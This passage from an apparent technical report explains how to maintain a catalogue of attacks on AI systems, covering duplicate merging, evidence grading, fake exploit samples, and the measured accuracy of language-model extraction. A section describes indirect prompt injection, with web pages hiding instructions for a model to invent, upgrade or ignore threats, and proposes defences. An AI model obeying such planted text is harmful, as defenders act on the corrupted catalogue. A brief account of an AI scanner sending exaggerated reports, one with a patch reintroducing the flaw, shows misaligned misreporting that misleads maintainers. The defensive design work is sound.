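Reports that share an identifier are the easiest to merge. The collector will already have merged those with the same CVE number, and software can also merge reports that cite the same paper or AI Incident Database number.

Nicknames need more care because one name can cover several flaws or unrelated activity. A keeper can link "PHP2Shell" to its two CVE numbers but shouldn't merge the two flaws, which have different causes. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that the company, which filters web traffic, stored about 250,000 requests in about 32 hours from tools with the nickname in their names. Senders labelled about a third of that traffic as defensive, and two look-alike campaigns were running alongside the real attacks. Software that merged everything called PHP2Shell would mix attacks with security checks.

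When reports share no identifier, software can compare their extracted records by cosine similarity, as the mapper does with definitions. The software should compare the method and target fields rather than whole articles, because two articles about different attacks on the same product share a lot of wording.

A high score alone doesn't justify an automatic merge. EchoLeak's CVE description mentions little more than command injection in Copilot and disclosure over a network, which could also describe several other Copilot flaws. Mistakes also spread from one record to the next. Suppose one report describes an email that makes an assistant leak files, another describes a web page that does the same, and a third describes a web page that makes a coding agent delete files. Each report resembles the next, so software that merges every linked pair will group all three, although the email leak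 and the deletion have little in common. With 1,000 records there are 499,500 pairs, so wrongly linking one pair in a thousand would create about 500 false links.

The software should therefore suggest pairs of reports to merge and leave the decision to a person. For vulnerabilities, a useful test is whether one fix would close both. For techniques, the reviewer can remove the product names and check whether one description covers both attacks. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are separate vulnerabilities, because one fix would not close both, but they probably use the same technique.

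Merging too few reports makes one threat look like several and wastes reviewers' time. The problem is growing because many people now search the same code with the same AI tools. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and HAProxy, which distributes web traffic between servers, have received reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

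Merging too much can hide a threat. If a keeper merged ShadowLeak into EchoLeak, the catalogue would list Microsoft's fix for Copilot as the fix for a flaw in ChatGPT, and nobody reading the merged record would notice. Wrongly merging two threats is usually worse than leaving a duplicate, so uncertain pairs should stay separate, with a link marked "possibly the same". The keeper should also save the original records so that a merge can be undone.

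### When several reports are one piece of evidence

Ten articles drawn from one blog post count as one piece of evidence, because if the post is wrong, all ten are wrong. The entry should list them as sources, but they shouldn't make the keeper more confident than the post alone would.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. In its odds form:

odds after a report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false)

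Suppose a security company reports that attackers have exploited a particular vulnerability. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) cites Google data showing that about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 was known by August to have been exploited, so the starting odds are about 1 to 430. If the company reports exploitation for 60% of exploited vulnerabilities and, by mistake, for 1% of the others, its report multiplies those odds by 60. They become 60 to 430, a probability of about 12%.

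If a second company investigates separately and has the same error rates, its report multiplies the odds by 60 again. The odds become 3,600 to 430, a probability of 89%. But if the second company only copies the first, it would publish the same report whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 12%.

| Evidence | Starting from 1 in 431 | Starting from 1.3% |
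|---|---|---|
| One report | 12% | 45% |
| Two copies of one report | 12% | 45% |
| Two independent reports | 89% | 98% |

The last column uses a higher estimate of how common exploitation is. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found confirmed exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered with AI in the first half of 2026. Joos describes this 1.3% as roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities, although it is more than five times Google's figure. The companies may define exploitation differently. For flaws in AI software, the lower estimate looks more accurate, since Google tracked 2,076 of them from January 2025 to August 2026 and only a handful had confirmed exploitation.

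Most repeated reports fall somewhere between a copy and an independent investigation. If an editor makes some checks and repeats 90% of true claims but only 45% of false ones, the article doubles the odds that the claim is true. In the first column, that raises the probability from 12% to 22%, still far below 89%.

To find out which reports are independent, the keeper has to trace each claim to whoever observed it. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, for example, takes its account of how researchers found the PHP flaws from WIRED, so the two articles count as one source. Shared errors can also point to a common source, because independent writers rarely make the same mistake. When the CVE numbers for PHP2Shell leaked on 20 October, they circulated with a severity score of 10.0 instead of the correct 9.2, so two articles that both gave 10.0 probably had a common origin.

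The discovery itself had better support. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that the security firm Calif found the flaws with OpenAI's models and Google's Wiz found them with its own. Two teams using different tools are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw. OpenAI also reportedly found the flaws independently, but Calif had worked in OpenAI's programme and used its models, so Calif's and OpenAI's findings may have more in common.

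Few security companies publish their own evidence. Vasan and colleagues cite a study in which 67% of vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. A claim that appears on many vendors' websites may therefore come from only one or two investigations. If the catalogue's keeper can't tell where two reports came from, it's safer to count them as one.

### What ATLAS's three grades mean

ATLAS records the strength of evidence in a single field, the maturity grade. MITRE defines three grades, and the current data file has techniques at each.

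| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in research | Journals and Conference Proceedings: reading published papers to learn how to attack a victim's AI |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system | Pre-Print Repositories: doing the same with papers that haven't been through peer review |
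| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: collecting public models, data sets and software |

The first two examples show how much a grade depends on MITRE's records. Attackers who read preprints surely read journals too, so the higher grade for preprints probably means that MITRE knows of an exercise in which somebody used them, but of no similar case for journals. A low grade can therefore reflect gaps in MITRE's records as much as an unproven attack.

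All three entries have empty reference lists in MITRE's file. The supporting evidence may be in ATLAS's case studies, but the entries don't identify which case study justified the grade. Sub-techniques have their own grades. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, while its sub-technique for data sets is only Demonstrated, so a red team should check the grade of the exact method it plans to test.

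Attacks that researchers have proposed but never tried don't meet the definition of Feasible. A keeper who wants to track them needs a separate list or a fourth label.

### What should raise a grade

The grade should rise when someone observes the attack working under more realistic conditions. PHP2Shell is a good grading exercise if we apply ATLAS's grades as though PHP were an AI system.

| Evidence | Highest grade it supports |
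|---|---|
| Exploit samples that don't work | None |
| Attack attempts with unknown results | None, if the grade requires success |
| A working exploit against a realistic server | Demonstrated |
| Attackers running code on a decoy server | Realized, with a note about the decoy |
| Confirmed break-ins | Realized |

The number of attempted attacks is a poor guide to how many succeed. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches, but Amazon couldn't determine whether such attempts would have worked on real systems. Millions more soon followed, but about three weeks after the patches, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

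VulnCheck's exploit was better evidence that the attack could work. According to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, the exploit worked against several PHP releases with a common memory protection switched on and error display set as recommended. The researcher Adel Karimi then recorded attackers running commands on his decoy servers. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports in *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding.

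It is debatable whether that makes the technique Realized. The attackers were real and their code ran, but another security specialist, quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, points out that the decoys offered favourable conditions. It seems reasonable to use the higher grade, note that the evidence came from a decoy, and remove the note once somebody confirms a break-in on a real system. CISA also added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, without naming any victims. If its staff relied on Karimi's recordings, the listing is not independent evidence.

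MITRE defines a Realized technique as one that an attacker "used", which could include a failed attempt. A catalogue's keeper should write down whether the grade requires success, so that reviewers grade the same evidence the same way.

### Whether a grade should ever fall

Red teams can waste time on an attack if its grade stays high after a defence blocks it. Lowering the grade would be a simple way to warn them.

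But the grade Realized describes the past, so a patch doesn't make it false. Defences also reach some systems long before others. PHP's developers issued no fix for versions 8.1 and older, and many of the more than five million internet addresses running PHP belong to systems nobody maintains. A fix for one product also leaves the technique available against others. Microsoft closed one data leak through links in Copilot in 2024, but the EchoLeak attack got data out of the same product a year later.

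It makes more sense to leave the grade unchanged and add a separate field for current status, which could list the versions last tested, the date and the result. "Realized; failed against the current release in September 2026" is much more informative to a red team than a downgrade to Demonstrated, which would wrongly suggest that no attacker had ever used the technique.

A grade should fall when the evidence for it turns out to be wrong. The security company Sophos first reported a successful PHP2Shell attack on a customer, then withdrew the claim on 22 October after further analysis showed only scanning and failed attempts. Any grade that depended on the first report should have gone back down that day.

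### False reports and exploit samples

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) covers attackers' use of AI. In it, the group complains about "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). After the PHP patches came out, hundreds of exploit samples that didn't work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

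Those fakes claimed to exploit two real flaws, so a catalogue keeper should reject a broken sample without rejecting the threat itself. Counting the samples as evidence is dangerous because someone who treated 300 of them as 300 demonstrations would have given PHP2Shell a higher grade before anyone outside the original research teams had shown that it worked.

Checking samples can be dangerous. An older Leiden University study examined 47,313 GitHub repositories of exploit code and found signs of malicious intent in 4,893 (10.3%), according to Information Security Buzz's *Thousands Of Fake PoC Exploits In GitHub Repositories Deliver Malware*. Some contained malware aimed at the people who download such code. Anyone who runs a sample should use an isolated machine. A catalogue keeper without one can wait to accept the claim until an independent researcher has reproduced it.

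Only about 5% of the vulnerability reports that the curl project received in 2025 were valid, according to Xakep's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026), a Russian account. Three or four people checked each report, which took from 30 minutes to three hours. At that rate, the team spent between 10 and 60 hours checking about 20 reports for every real vulnerability it found.

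Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, examines one invented report in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The faulty function it named didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugging session was made up. Checking whether the named function exists takes seconds, so it should come before any attempt to reproduce the crash. For a report about an AI system, the equivalent is to check that the model version and any cited paper exist.

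The project tried several ways to discourage such reports. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes a form that required people to declare their use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026 the project received another 20 submissions, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project stopped paying for reports.

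In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that invented reports have been practically gone since spring, and that people used AI to some extent in all of the hundreds of recent submissions. Rejecting text because a model wrote it would now mean rejecting reports of real vulnerabilities too.

The remaining problem is exaggeration. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts.

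| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The 45 reports had a precision of 0.11 as reports of vulnerabilities and 0.91 as reports of faults of any kind. The low figure is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic had rated 44 of them as low severity and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The last report was the most worrying because its proposed patch would have replaced correct code with code that had the flaw described in the report.

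A collector can now pick up such claims before anyone has checked them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that, since 26 October, curl has required people to submit reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders can help the overloaded maintainers. Each report starts with the label "ASSESS" and later gets a severity or "NONE". A keeper who collects from public bug trackers should store that label, leave unassessed claims out of the catalogue and check later for the result.

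### Instructions hidden in a source

A source can also contain an attack on the software that reads it. A web page might include instructions, invisible to human visitors, for a language model to record a made-up attack, give it the highest grade or ignore a flaw in a certain company's product. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot used this technique, called indirect prompt injection. A threat catalogue is an obvious target because its readers act on what it contains.

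Filtering out anything that looks like an instruction would often remove evidence the catalogue's keeper needs, because honest papers about prompt injection quote malicious prompts.

The extractor should instead treat the whole document as data. Its prompt can mark where the document begins and ends and tell the model not to follow any instructions between the marks. This helps, but a model may still follow instructions in a cleverly written page, so the rest of the system should limit what happens if it does.

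The most effective limit is to give the model that reads the page no tools. It should only be able to return text in a fixed set of fields, not open links, send messages or edit the catalogue. If each document is also processed in a separate session, a hostile page can corrupt only the records extracted from it.

The check used for honest sources, which requires a quoted passage and tests whether it supports the claim, also catches some of that corruption. But it only establishes that the page contains the claim, so a page that describes an invented attack in convincing detail will pass easily.

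The keeper should therefore hold back any new entry that rests on one unfamiliar source until a person has checked it or an independent source supports it. This can delay the listing of real threats, because a new threat often appears in only one paper. Reviewers should be able to see the held entries and how long each has waited, so that delays don't go unnoticed.

None of these measures reliably catches an omission. If hidden text causes the model to report that a page describes no attack, there is no record to check. As a precaution, a person can review any document that contains several attack-related terms but produced no records, along with a small random sample of the other documents that produced none.

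### Withdrawing a false source

Some false claims will get through anyway, and the keeper then has to find everything that depended on them, which is possible only if the system has stored each statement's provenance from the start.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Statement | A unique number and the claim itself |
| Source | Author, publisher, title, address and publication date |
| Stored copy | The text as collected, with the date |
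| Passage | The words that support the claim |
| Origin | The earlier source it relies on, or "own observation" |
| Processing | The versions of the model, prompt and catalogue |
| Merges | Which records the keeper joined, and why |
| Review | The reviewer, date and decision |
| Status | Current, corrected or withdrawn, with the date and reason |
| Uses | Every entry, grade, date and prompt example that depends on the statement |

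Suppose a keeper had graded a technique Realized because of Sophos's first report and two news articles that repeated it. When Sophos withdrew the claim, the keeper would mark the report's statement "withdrawn" and use the origin field to find the two articles. The grade would then have no support and would return to its earlier level. If the entry had also cited Karimi's recordings, the grade could have stayed at Realized.

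Sophos still said that attackers had scanned for the flaws and tried to exploit them, so those statements should remain. Marking the entire source false would discard good evidence.

The uses field matters because a false claim can spread inside the system. The claim may have set the date of first public evidence or led a reviewer to merge two records. If the mapper's prompt includes it as an example, it will keep affecting new classifications until someone removes it.

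The keeper should leave the withdrawn statement on file but hide it from ordinary readers. News sites don't always correct old articles, and without a record of the withdrawal, the collector could later find an uncorrected one and add the same false claim again.

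## How far automated results can be trusted and what people must check

A model can misread an honest source and produce a false entry. Two studies have measured how often language models make such mistakes when reading about ordinary computer intrusions. Neither study covers attacks on AI systems, and the newest of these are probably harder for models to interpret because less has been written about them.

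### Full reports compared with short passages

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about campaigns that 86 hacking groups ran between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. Earlier researchers had mostly tested extraction on sentences and paragraphs of about 20 to 100 words.

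For each report, the model had to name the group, the campaign (the group plus a start date), the CVE numbers of the flaws the group exploited and, from a fixed list, the attack vector (how the group got in). The table gives the range across the three models when the prompt contained no examples.

| Detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
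| CVE numbers | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

Most of the wrong CVE numbers were probably real numbers for flaws used in other attacks. A long report often mentions flaws that the same group used in another campaign, or that another group used. Checking that the number appears in the report won't catch this mistake.

Short passages are also easier because they contain fewer irrelevant details. Suppose a model finds every relevant detail but wrongly accepts one irrelevant detail in 20. It can't make that mistake in a paragraph that contains only four relevant details. If a report contains the same four and 40 irrelevant ones, the model will return two of the irrelevant ones on average, and its precision will fall to 4/6, or 0.67.

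Mezzi and colleagues compare their precision of 0.76 with 0.83 to 0.89 in earlier work on short texts, but that work used different tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A better experiment would give the same model a paragraph about each campaign and then a full report on it. The paper includes only one such example, in which the model got everything right from the paragraph but returned extra groups and dates from the report.

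Adding examples to the prompt and fine-tuning had mixed results in Mezzi and colleagues' tests, though they conclude that neither helps much. Examples raised F1 for CVE numbers by three to six points in all three models and lowered it for group names by three to seven. The test set was only about 105 reports (30% of the data), so some of these changes could be due to chance. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered GPT-4o's for group names from 0.87 to 0.68. A catalogue keeper should therefore score each field separately before adopting either method.

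Invented answers were much more common when the models worked from memory. Given only a group's name and a short description, they listed CVE numbers with a precision of 0.10 to 0.21, so about 80% to 90% were wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' CTIConnect benchmark, ten models averaged under 5% when they had to match entries in one security catalogue to entries in another from memory, although a good search made the same task fairly easy. An extractor should never fill an empty field with an identifier from the model's memory.

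### Different answers on repeated runs

Mezzi and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times with settings that minimise random variation, but the scores still varied slightly. The interval around the average score was at most 0.03 wide for extraction and reached 0.06 for answers from memory.

Two runs can have the same score but find different threats, so these narrow intervals don't show that the runs agree. Suppose a document set contains 100 threats and each run finds 80, a recall of 0.80. The runs might find the same 80, but if their misses are independent, they will disagree on about 32 threats. To check agreement, the keeper has to compare the runs threat by threat, which the study doesn't do.

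Vasan and colleagues dealt with variation by running each test three times and keeping whatever appeared in at least two runs. This works well for removing occasional errors, but it also removes threats that the model finds in only one run.

| Chance of appearing in one run | In at least two of three | In at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |
| 10% | 3% | 27% |

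A new attack described in unfamiliar wording might well be in the 30% row, and the two-out-of-three rule would make it even easier to miss. For a threat catalogue, it's better to keep every threat that appears in any run and have a person check those on which the runs disagree.

### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

If a model's confidence were reliable, a keeper could publish the confident answers and review only the others. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers group the answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

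calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because the other two models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.25 for campaigns, 0.28 for CVE numbers and 0.16 for groups. A model that assigned a probability of 97% to every campaign answer and got 72% of them right would have an error of 0.25, so GPT-4o probably assigned probabilities close to 100% to nearly all its answers.

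The Brier score, another measure in the study, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and stating 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. GPT-4o did worse than that, scoring 0.26 for campaigns and 0.32 for CVE numbers. The worst case came after fine-tuning, when the model listed CVE numbers from memory and got none right, with a calibration error of 0.91.

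Part of the problem may be how the researchers calculated confidence. They multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens (word fragments) in an answer, which makes long answers look less certain than short ones. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.97, gets a confidence of only 74%.

Badly calibrated confidence scores can still help a keeper decide what to review first, if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Neither measure tests this directly, but the keeper can sort the reference set by confidence and compare the error rates at the top and bottom. The keeper can also replace the model's stated confidence with its measured accuracy, so that if answers given at 95% confidence were right 75% of the time, the reviewer sees 75%. This correction will be least reliable for new threats, since the reference set contains few of them.

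### Three kinds of failure

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why models fail. They tested 15 models on 28 tasks. Eight were general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven had been adapted for security work. They sorted the failures into three classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | General models | Security models |
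|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model connects things that merely appear together | 20% | 12% |
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources conflict, or an old source conflicts with a newer one | 36% | 26% |
| Constrained generalisation | The model can't cope with unfamiliar threats or settings | 34% | 31% |

(The percentages are shares of the whole data set. They overlap because one answer can fail in several ways.)

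GPT-5 drew a typical spurious correlation from Microsoft's monthly security bulletins, which each list many flaws. When a threat report mentioned one flaw, GPT-5 concluded that the attackers had also exploited all the others in the same bulletin. The same could easily happen with an advisory that lists several flaws in an AI agent.

The figures that matter most for a catalogue are those for unseen threats, a subtype of the third class that affected 22% of cases for general models and 28% for security models. Extra training on security texts seems to have helped the models with familiar material but made them less flexible, so anyone cataloguing new threats should probably start with a general model.

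Few of the tasks had simple right answers, so Meng and colleagues first scored each answer by its similarity to a reference text. They sorted the answers into bands by score, read a few in each band to decide which scores meant failure, and applied those cutoffs to the rest. People drafted the list of failure types from a small sample, and a language model then classified the remaining failures. Any case the model labelled "other" went back to a person, who might add a new type. Finally, four models voted twice on each case, and people decided whenever the models disagreed or a model's two votes differed, which happened in fewer than 1.8% of cases.

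That is a sensible way to build categories, and people who maintain a catalogue could copy it, but it gives only rough percentages. A correct answer in unusual words can get a low similarity score, and the models could see each other's votes before the second round, which encourages agreement. The researchers checked their method by comparing its totals for each type with those from human annotators. The totals were close, but two sets of labels can have the same totals and still differ on many individual cases.

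The study also tested remedies, one of which is to change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the victim's industry, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was probably relying on the wrong evidence. Applying this check raised GPT-5's F1 for extracting attack techniques from 0.751 to 0.783.

Searching for recent, dated sources cut failures from outdated evidence in general models from 17.5% to 4.3%, but failures on unseen threats fell only from 22.3% to 19.6%. Instructing the model to offer cautious hypotheses and mark unknowns reduced failures on unseen threats to 11.5%. Some of that improvement may come from the model marking more answers as unknown, but this is still useful because a reviewer can act on "unknown" but not on a mistake that looks like an answer.

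### Tests that start from finished reports

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025. Vasan and colleagues used three models from 2026, but on different tasks, so their results can't show whether newer models are better calibrated or more consistent.

Their review identifies a general weakness in how researchers test these systems. Of the 123 papers it covers, 71 deal with using threat intelligence that somebody has already shared, and only 16 with producing it. Tests that start from published reports are easier because an analyst has already sorted the information.

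Organisations almost never release the evidence behind their reports, so Vasan and colleagues created their own to test the harder task. They ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox and re-enacted five real campaigns on a small network. They used a few of these cases to adjust their prompts, then scored the rest once with the final version, so that the prompts were not tuned to the cases used for scoring.

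Experts had labelled 1,472 indicators (traces that reveal an attack, such as files and network addresses) in the 45 sandbox reports kept for scoring. The models found between 363 and 461 of them, a recall of 0.25 to 0.31. They tended to report whatever looked malicious and overlook files with ordinary names, even when the malware had altered them. A simple rule that returned everything the malware had created or changed found all 1,472 but also returned 2,115 false positives.

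Checking the format isn't enough. In another of their tests, the models had to write up findings in STIX, with links between each tool and the techniques it was used for. Every file was valid, but only 38 of GPT-5.5's 67 links and 38 of GLM 5.2's 73 were right. Software that received these files would have accepted all the false links.

For attacks on AI, the equivalent of raw evidence is the log of what an agent read and did. A model that correctly extracts an attack from a paper may miss it in such a log. This matters less if a catalogue's maintainers collect only published documents. But a new threat often first appears in public in a rough bug report or forum post, and test scores from polished reports will be higher than the model's accuracy on those.

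### Splitting a test by date

Another problem with published texts is that the model may have read them in training. Mezzi and colleagues chose campaigns up to 2020 partly because the models should already have known about them. That makes the models' mediocre scores more worrying, because they wouldn't have the same prior knowledge of a new threat.

What a model learned in training can also be out of date. For example, a model trained before September 2025 would know ATLAS's "AI Agent Tool Invocation" only by its old name. Giving the mapper the current definitions fixes the name, but the model may still interpret the category in its old sense.

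A test split by date can measure how much a model depends on what it saw in training. The catalogue's keeper separates threats that became public before the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data, from those that became public later. If the model does much worse on the later threats, its overall score overstates how well it will handle new ones. For example, a model that scores 0.85 on old threats and 0.70 on new ones will average about 0.84 on a test where 90% of the threats are old.

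The split has to be based on the date of the threat, not the date of the document. A 2026 article about EchoLeak doesn't test a model on anything new. The documents in the two groups should also be similar in length and type of source, or the comparison will partly measure those differences.

Small test groups give imprecise results. With 50 threats in each group, a drop from 0.85 to 0.70 has a margin of error of 16 points at 95% confidence, so it could be chance. With 200 in each group, the margin is about eight points. Collecting 200 new AI threats takes time, and they may no longer count as new when a model with a later cutoff is released. The keeper therefore needs to keep adding to the test set and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

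### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

The Waseda pipeline extracts threat actions with a precision of 0.85. Suppose its mapper then chooses the right category 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of entries with both a correct action and a correct category is:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Out of 1,000 entries, 680 are correct, 150 describe something the source doesn't support, and 170 describe a real action but put it in the wrong category. These figures exclude threats the extractor missed.

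Extraction and mapping errors are probably not independent, because a confusing document makes both stages harder. Suppose half the documents are easy, with accuracy of 0.95 at each stage, and half are hard, with 0.75 for extraction and 0.65 for mapping. The averages are still 0.85 and 0.80, and the share of entries that are right overall rises slightly, from 68% to 70%. But that share is about 90% for easy documents and only 49% for hard ones, which include the unfamiliar material where most new threats will be.

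With averages of 0.85 for extraction and 0.80 for mapping, the overall figure can be from 65% to 80%. It is 65% if no entry has both kinds of error, and 80% if every extraction error falls on an entry that the mapper would also have got wrong.

A mapper's accuracy also depends on the output of the earlier stages. In a sample of 100 CTIConnect questions, the strongest models scored 89% when the search returned the right evidence. When it returned the wrong evidence, GPT-5 scored 42%. If the mapper's score of 0.80 comes from records written by experts, it will probably do worse on records written by a program, because even accurate ones may omit the detail that determines the category.

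Longer chains of tasks give mistakes more chances to spread. In a separate benchmark of threat hunting, Meng and colleagues arrange 30 tasks so that later ones use the results of earlier ones. Recommending a response, for example, depends on identifying the attacker correctly. Their study of failures includes a case about the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file transfer program. The analysis first classified a specific flaw as a generic attack on web servers, then attributed the attacks to the wrong group because of a tool associated with that group, and finally underestimated how many organisations would be affected.

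A second model can check the entries, but this works better if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it rejects 80% of the 320 wrong entries and, by mistake, 5% of the 680 right ones. That leaves 646 right and 64 wrong, so 91% of the remaining entries are right. If it misses many of the same errors as the first model and rejects only 40% of the wrong entries, 77% of the remaining entries are right.

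### Entries that a person should always check

When a third of the entries are wrong, reviewers have to check all of them. Once automated checks cut the error rate to a few per cent, reviewers can concentrate on the entries where a mistake would do the most damage.

| Entry or change | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|
| A threat that matches no category | Whether it is new, or an old threat in different words |
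| A new entry with one unfamiliar source | Whether the source is believable |
| A change of maturity grade | Whether the evidence meets the definition |
| A merger, or the removal of an entry | Whether defenders would lose anything they need |
| A claim about who carried out an attack | Whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse somebody |
| An entry on which runs or sources disagree | Which version is right, or whether to record both |

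Most of these cases are rare, so checking every one shouldn't take long. Disagreements between runs could be more common. If there are too many, the prompt or the category definitions probably need fixing.

### Sampling the rest

The keeper can check the remaining entries by sampling. If *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the margin of error, the number of entries needed for 95% confidence is:

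n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points requires checking 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or 457 entries after rounding up. At ten minutes each, that takes 76 hours. The formula assumes a very large number of entries. If there are only 1,000, a sample of 314 is enough.

The estimate is less precise if the error rate is higher than expected. With 457 entries and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points instead of two. The keeper should decide the highest acceptable error rate in advance, and review the whole batch if the sample's rate exceeds it.

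An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in rare categories. If 3% of 900 entries in common categories are wrong, and 25% of 100 entries in rare categories are wrong, the overall rate is only 5.2%. A sample of 457 entries spread over ATLAS's 170 or so techniques would include fewer than three per technique on average, too few to reveal such a problem. It's better to sample the rare categories more heavily and weight each group's results by its number of entries when calculating the overall rate.

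To find threats the extractor missed, someone has to read a few complete documents without seeing its results, list the threats in them, and compare that list with the extractor's. Sampling finished entries can't reveal these omissions.

### Why reviewers accept plausible suggestions

These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every error. In practice, people tend to accept a computer's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Reviewing threat entries encourages this bias because most suggestions are right, so careful checking rarely seems worth the effort. Rejecting a suggestion also means finding a better answer, which takes longer than the one click needed to accept it. Finally, the software shows the reviewer a passage chosen because it supports the entry, so the reviewer may not look for contradicting evidence elsewhere in the source.

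In Vasan and colleagues' survey, 16 of the 18 professionals doubted that AI could reliably filter raw logs, and 13 expected it to introduce inaccuracies into shared data. This general scepticism may not be much protection, because someone who distrusts the software can still find a particular suggestion reasonable after reviewing dozens of others.

A keeper can measure the problem by mixing in some entries that are known to be wrong. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, they are finding about 60% of errors. When they report an error rate of 3% in the ordinary sample, the true rate is then nearer 3% / 0.60, or 5%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the same reviewers would miss the same share of errors. (The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. Reviewers will easily catch absurd ones, and the test will make them look better than they are.)

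For at least part of the sample, reviewers should read the source and choose a category before they see the software's choice. This takes longer, but it prevents the software's choice from influencing theirs. Experts often disagree with each other, so the reviewer isn't always right when the two choices differ. A second reviewer should settle those cases without knowing which choice came from the software.

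### The case for more automation

Carefully reviewing every proposed entry can keep new threats out of the catalogue. Suppose software proposes 1,000 entries a month and each takes ten minutes to review, or about 167 hours in total. A reviewer with 120 hours a month gets through 720, so the backlog grows by 280 a month. After a year, 3,360 entries are waiting, and a defender who consults the catalogue won't find any of them. NVD's backlog grew for much the same reason.

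People who can't keep up also start ignoring material. Mezzi and colleagues cite a study in which companies had cut their intake of raw vulnerability information by 95%. Some of what they dropped was surely irrelevant to them, but nobody checks the discarded reports for relevant ones.

Now suppose the keeper always checks 200 of the 1,000 entries and samples the other 800. A sample of 291 gives the same two-point margin, so the reviewer reads 491 entries in about 82 hours and has time left over. The other 509 go into the catalogue unread. If 5% of them are wrong, the catalogue gains about 25 false entries a month, which seems acceptable if it avoids a backlog of 280. If 32% are wrong, as in the two-stage example, the catalogue gains about 163, and defenders would soon stop trusting it.

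The case for automating a change depends mostly on the measured error rate, which will differ between kinds of change. Adding a source to an existing entry and copying a publication date are both low-risk and easy to undo, so software could probably do them alone after a fairly short trial. Assigning a familiar attack to a common category might be the next task to automate. Entries that no person has read should carry a label such as "not yet reviewed", so that a red team can use them for ideas and an auditor can leave them out.

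Alternatives to language models aren't always better. Vasan and colleagues compared the models with Sigma, a public library of detection rules that security specialists maintain, on the sandbox reports. The rules identified attack techniques with an F1 of 0.16, compared with about 0.71 for the models. The rules missed 217 of the 254 techniques, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 27. However, Claude also reported 161 techniques that the experts hadn't labelled, which a reviewer would have had to remove.

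## Revising the categories without breaking older records

Revising a catalogue's categories can make the labels on older records inaccurate. Security teams have labelled past incidents, detection rules, test plans and audit reports with ATT&CK and ATLAS categories, and most of those labels stay the same when MITRE publishes a new version. Categories can change in six ways, each with a different effect on old records.

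| Change | Example | Effect on records already labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Add | ATLAS gained entries for AI agents in September 2025 | Old labels stay valid, but some records would fit a new entry better |
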